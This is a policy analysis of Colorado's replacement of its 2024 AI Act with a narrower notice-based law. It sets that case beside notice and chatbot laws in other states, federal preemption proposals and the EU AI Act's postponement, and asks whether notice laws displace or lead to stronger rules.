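Governor Jared Polis signed the act with doubts. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and soon set up a working group to revise the act. Legislators could not agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they only delayed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

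xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Its complaint made six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The company argued that developing a model is an expressive act, and that the duty of care would force it to change its training data and its instructions to the model to suit the state's views.

On 24 April the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, while excusing some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

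The defendant, Colorado attorney general Philip Weiser, agreed to delay enforcement and joined xAI in asking the court for a pause. The judge ordered him not to open even an investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the act. The order also covered any replacement the legislature passed that session.

The legislature then passed SB 26-189 by an overwhelming majority, and Polis signed it on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the 2024 act. He had 30 days to decide but signed it almost immediately, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

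### What Colorado cut, kept and added

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None | Cut |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None | Cut |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | None | Cut |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | None | Cut |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Yes, unless obvious | None | Cut |
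| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes; a prominent posting or link is enough | Kept |
| Explanation after a refusal | The main reasons | The decision and the software's part in it, within 30 days | Kept in a new form |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable | Kept, with a new condition and a fuller definition |
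| Documents from developer to deployer | Yes | Yes, with news of major updates | Kept |
| Three-year records | Impact assessments | Whatever is needed to show compliance | Changed |
| Contracts that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination | No rule | Void | Added |

The 2024 act already let people correct their data and appeal, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rights in the new act as enhanced. The main improvement is that the new act specifies what counts as a real review. The new act also dropped the old act's chatbot notice, which would have been notice-only on its own, along with the stronger duties.

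The cuts removed every duty to look for discrimination. Suppose a lender's software approves 60 per cent of applicants under 40 and 45 per cent of older applicants with similar finances. Under the 2024 act, the yearly assessment should have uncovered the gap. Under the 2026 act, each rejected applicant gets a letter about her own case. A reviewer who reopens her file sees one borderline application, and the act doesn't require anyone to compare it with the others.

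Discrimination is still illegal. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* confirms that developers and deployers can both face claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws, with fault divided between them, and that complying with the new act is no defence. A rejected applicant can also ask for the name and version of the software, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. That information would help her lawyer begin a case, but she would first have to suspect discrimination.

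The new act is harder to avoid than New York City's hiring-tool law. It applies whenever the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so an employer can't avoid it by giving a score the same weight as a test and an interview. But the employer is still the first to judge whether the act covers its software.

The legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 to enforce Colorado's new AI law in its first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or roughly 100 working days. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, though, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. He must also report his enforcement actions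 to the legislature each January from 2028, but that duty is in the same subsection as the grace period and expires with it, so the law guarantees only two reports.

Some sectors have different rules. Most health-care providers only have to give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", except in decisions about jobs and financial assistance. Insurers that follow Colorado's older law on algorithms, which prohibits unfair discrimination, count as complying with the new act. The legislature therefore left in place a substantive rule on algorithms in insurance.

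### Whether notice displaced the old law or rescued part of it

EPIC said the new act removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is a fair description of the text. Whether the notice-based version caused their removal depends on what would have happened to the old act without it.

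The 2024 act would have taken effect on 30 June, but nobody would have been allowed to enforce it. Companies would have faced the duty of care in practice only if the court had refused to block the act and the legislature had then left it alone. Neither was likely, because the governor had wanted changes since the day he signed the act, the legislature had already postponed it once, and the attorney general had agreed not to enforce it yet.

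The dates also suggest that federal pressure explains only part of the retreat. Polis raised his objections in 2024 and legislators postponed the act in August 2025, but President Trump's order against state AI laws came that December and the lawsuits the following April. The lawsuits may have hastened the outcome. They also probably affected which provisions survived, because the Justice Department's argument concerned the duty to prevent unequal outcomes and would hardly apply to a letter explaining a refusal.

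A supporter of the displacement view could answer that the replacement made it easier to abandon the old act. Legislators who would have been embarrassed to repeal a law against discrimination could vote to replace it with a law requiring explanations and reviews. Without that option, some might have fought for a weaker duty of care, or for impact assessments in hiring alone. The vote gives this some support, since an overwhelming majority is unusual for an AI law that had divided the state for two years.

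The sponsors' behaviour suggests that the notice-based act saved parts of the 2024 act more than it displaced them. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement, and the two House sponsors of 2024, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, added their names to it. All three evidently preferred the replacement to another year of defending the original. The best reading is that the replacement saved the rights to an explanation, a correction and a review, and that the duty of care was failing before anyone drafted it. The impact assessments are the hardest loss to judge, because they might have survived in a narrower form.

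### Sequences that ran the other way

New York's price notice law is the best example of a notice law that may have led to a stronger rule, because the bill that followed covers the same practice. Seven months after the notice law took effect, the legislature passed a ban on personalised pricing, which is now before the governor. The notice may have helped by showing shoppers a strange disclosure during the Christmas sales. But Consumer Reports' investigation of Instacart, published during those seven months, may also have contributed, and Maryland restricted personalised grocery prices without first requiring a notice.

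Maine passed a chatbot notice law in 2025 and a limit on therapy chatbots in 2026. The second law covers a narrower and more dangerous use and shares little with the first except the technology. Illinois had already restricted AI therapy in 2025, so Maine's legislators had a model to copy and did not need to get the idea from their own notice law.

California passed its bot notice law in 2018 and its companion-chatbot law, which requires protocols for users who mention suicide, in 2025. By then chatbots were far more convincing, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, supported the bill. The 2018 law seems to have contributed little to the new one. In 2025 the legislature also shelved AB 410, a bill to strengthen the 2018 law, and New York passed its own companion-chatbot law without a general chatbot notice law to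 build on.

California's rules for the most powerful models began with a failed bill. SB 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, a day after he signed AB 2013, the training-data disclosure law. At the time, this looked like a clear case of a governor choosing disclosure over substantive rules.

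A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts who has co-written the main federal bill on the subject, calls it the first law in the country to require annual independent safety audits of leading AI developers (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). She adds that California will soon certify the evaluators who work with these developers, and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act.

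One part of SB 1047, the audits, came back in another state within two years. This sequence fits the stepping-stone view better than the others do, because the three state laws regulate the same few companies and each later legislature could copy from the earlier ones. Trahan describes the same shift in Congress, saying that safety and transparency requirements once looked like the most her side could hope for and are now "table stakes". But she is promoting her own bill, which gives her reason to present past compromises as progress. The sequence also began with a bill stronger than any that followed, so SB 53 could equally count as the compromise that ended the attempt to impose a duty of care in California.

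In 2025 Utah narrowed its notice duty for licensed professionals, but it also passed a law on mental-health chatbots. The broad duty on professionals had lasted about a year. Companies and professions can press for repeal of a notice requirement as they do for a heavier rule, so legislators can't count on it to stay in place while they work on the next rule.

### Using up the will to act

Exhaustion is the hardest form of displacement to detect, because it results in bills never being written. American privacy law is the most plausible historical case. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, almost three decades after the Federal Trade Commission chose to rely on privacy policies. Companies and officials could point to those policies when anyone asked for stronger protection. But industry opposition could also explain Congress's inaction, and several states did pass privacy laws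 that go well beyond notice.

Food labels, by contrast, made a ban less costly. The trans fat line had already led many manufacturers to replace partially hydrogenated oils before the Food and Drug Administration acted against them in 2015. An AI notice would have a similar effect only if it led companies to develop alternatives, and a chatbot label gives them little reason to do so.

Connecticut fits poorly with both the view that notice laws lead to stronger rules and the view that they displace them, because it had no notice law of its own. Its 2025 bill, which would have left mainly disclosure duties, failed. In 2026 the state passed chatbot rules that include substantive protections for children.

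### Federal preemption

Congress could end the argument in the states by overriding their laws. The House tried in 2025 with a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. According to Trahan, the White House then tried and failed to put a ban into a defence bill.

The executive order of December 2025 comes closest to using a notice rule to displace state laws. It created a task force to sue states and told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. If the commission adopted one and courts accepted its authority, a developer might meet the federal standard by publishing information and then argue that a state's audit requirement conflicted with it. A disclosure rule that did not override state law would leave the audit requirement in force.

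| Proposal | What it would do to state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenge them in court; consider a federal disclosure standard | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard | A recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Override state laws on model development for three years | A discussion draft, since reworked |
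| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Treat state laws that conflict with federal regulation as already overridden | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties on developers in three areas | In a House committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones | An outline for the next Congress |

The June draft would mainly have displaced notice laws. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists California's training-data law, AB 2013, as one the draft would override, because AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, including start-ups and open-source projects. Voluntary federal standards would have replaced part of California's requirement to mark AI-made images, video and audio. The draft would have turned the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315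 into national law, and outside organisations would have checked whether the largest developers were reducing catastrophic risks. It also proposed $100 million a year for the federal office that would run the system, up from $15 million now.

Congress's draft borrowed its text from three state laws, as the stepping-stone view predicts, but it would have barred states from adding to that text for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's wording could override those three laws. State laws on how companies use AI, including chatbot notice laws, would have survived.

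On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption of state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

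Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, narrowed the preemption over seven weeks and introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar new state obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Training-data summaries don't clearly fall into any of these categories, so AB 2013 would probably survive. Illinois probably could not require audits twice a year instead of once. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which state attorneys general could also seek if they opted in. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version, according to Capitol Releases.

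In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft that takes a different approach. It would override some state AI laws but also impose a substantive federal rule, a duty of care on chatbot developers. Congress has enacted neither draft, and any bill still pending will lapse on 3 January 2027.

Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum. Her revision would also put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, make developers report near misses, and let the government order a model paused. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), any such bill is unlikely to become law while President Trump is in office, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters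 could instead attach it to one of the routine bills Congress must pass each year.

A federal floor would remove most of the danger that federal disclosure rules cancel stronger state rules, but someone would have to decide which rule is stronger. Suppose federal law requires a confidential audit every year, and a state requires an audit every two years and makes the developer publish the results. The state's rule would give the public more information but the regulator fewer audits. Broadband Breakfast lists who would make such decisions as an open question.

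### The European postponement

European legislators put notice duties and substantive duties in the same statute, the AI Act of 2024, so neither kind came first. When they amended it in 2026, they kept the notice duties almost on schedule but postponed the rules for high-risk software in fields such as hiring until December 2027, a delay of 16 months.

The official reasons were that the technical standards developers needed to show compliance were late and that several governments had not yet chosen enforcement authorities. A chatbot label needs no technical standard. In 2025, dozens of European company heads had also asked for a two-year pause, and they had far more to gain from delaying risk management and data-quality rules than from delaying a label.

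However, the postponement also delayed a notice requirement. The AI Act requires employers to tell job applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. This requirement is part of the high-risk rules, so it and the stronger protections for applicants won't apply until December 2027. The postponement did not affect the notice requirement for chatbots, such as a hotel's booking bot.

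Colorado's experience gives some reason to doubt the new date, since its legislators also postponed their substantive duties before dropping them. European legislators have not dropped theirs, and doing so would require the Commission to propose another amendment and both Parliament and the member states to agree to it. If the high-risk duties begin on schedule, the notices will have filled a 16-month gap without displacing stronger rules. If legislators postpone those duties again, companies and officials will have grown used to an AI Act that, for ordinary businesses, consists largely of notices and a few bans.

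### Why these cases cannot settle causation

Nobody can know what would have happened if Colorado had kept its 2024 act, or if Newsom had vetoed AB 2013 as well as SB 1047 in California. There were also other obvious causes. Deaths linked to chatbots, a press investigation and a change in public opinion about AI all pushed legislators towards stronger rules in 2025 and 2026, whether or not their state already had a notice law.

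States that pass one AI law may be the kind that pass others. California and Utah have active legislatures with members who specialise in technology, and such states will tend to pass a notice law and then a stronger one even if the first has no effect on the second. This makes the evidence for the stepping-stone view look stronger than it is. Timing creates a bias in the other direction. Replacement is visible on the day a governor signs the bill, but a stepping stone may take as long as the seven years between California's bot law and its companion-chatbot law, so an early count will miss some of them.

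Comparing all the states would not solve the problem, because there are too few. Suppose 30 per cent of states without a notice law pass a stronger rule within three years, compared with 50 per cent of states with a notice law. Researchers would need about 93 states in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With 25 in each group, they could expect to detect only a difference as large as 30 versus about 70 per cent. Legislators also copy one another, so the states are not independent tests.

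Committee records offer a more direct way to check whether passing a notice law makes legislators less willing to pass stronger rules. In California, legislative staff write an analysis of each bill, and opponents' letters often argue that existing law already covers the subject. If these documents regularly cited a notice law as a reason to reject a stronger bill, that would be good evidence of the effect. If they cited it as a foundation for the stronger bill, or never mentioned it, there would be less reason to suspect one.

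Researchers could also use bills that failed by accident. Some legislatures must adjourn on a fixed date, so a bill with enough support can die because its final vote came too late. Comparing states where a notice bill passed in the last week of the session with states where one ran out of time would separate the effect of the law from the politics that produced it. Close votes would also work, but notice bills seldom have them. AB 2013, for example, ended with no votes against it.
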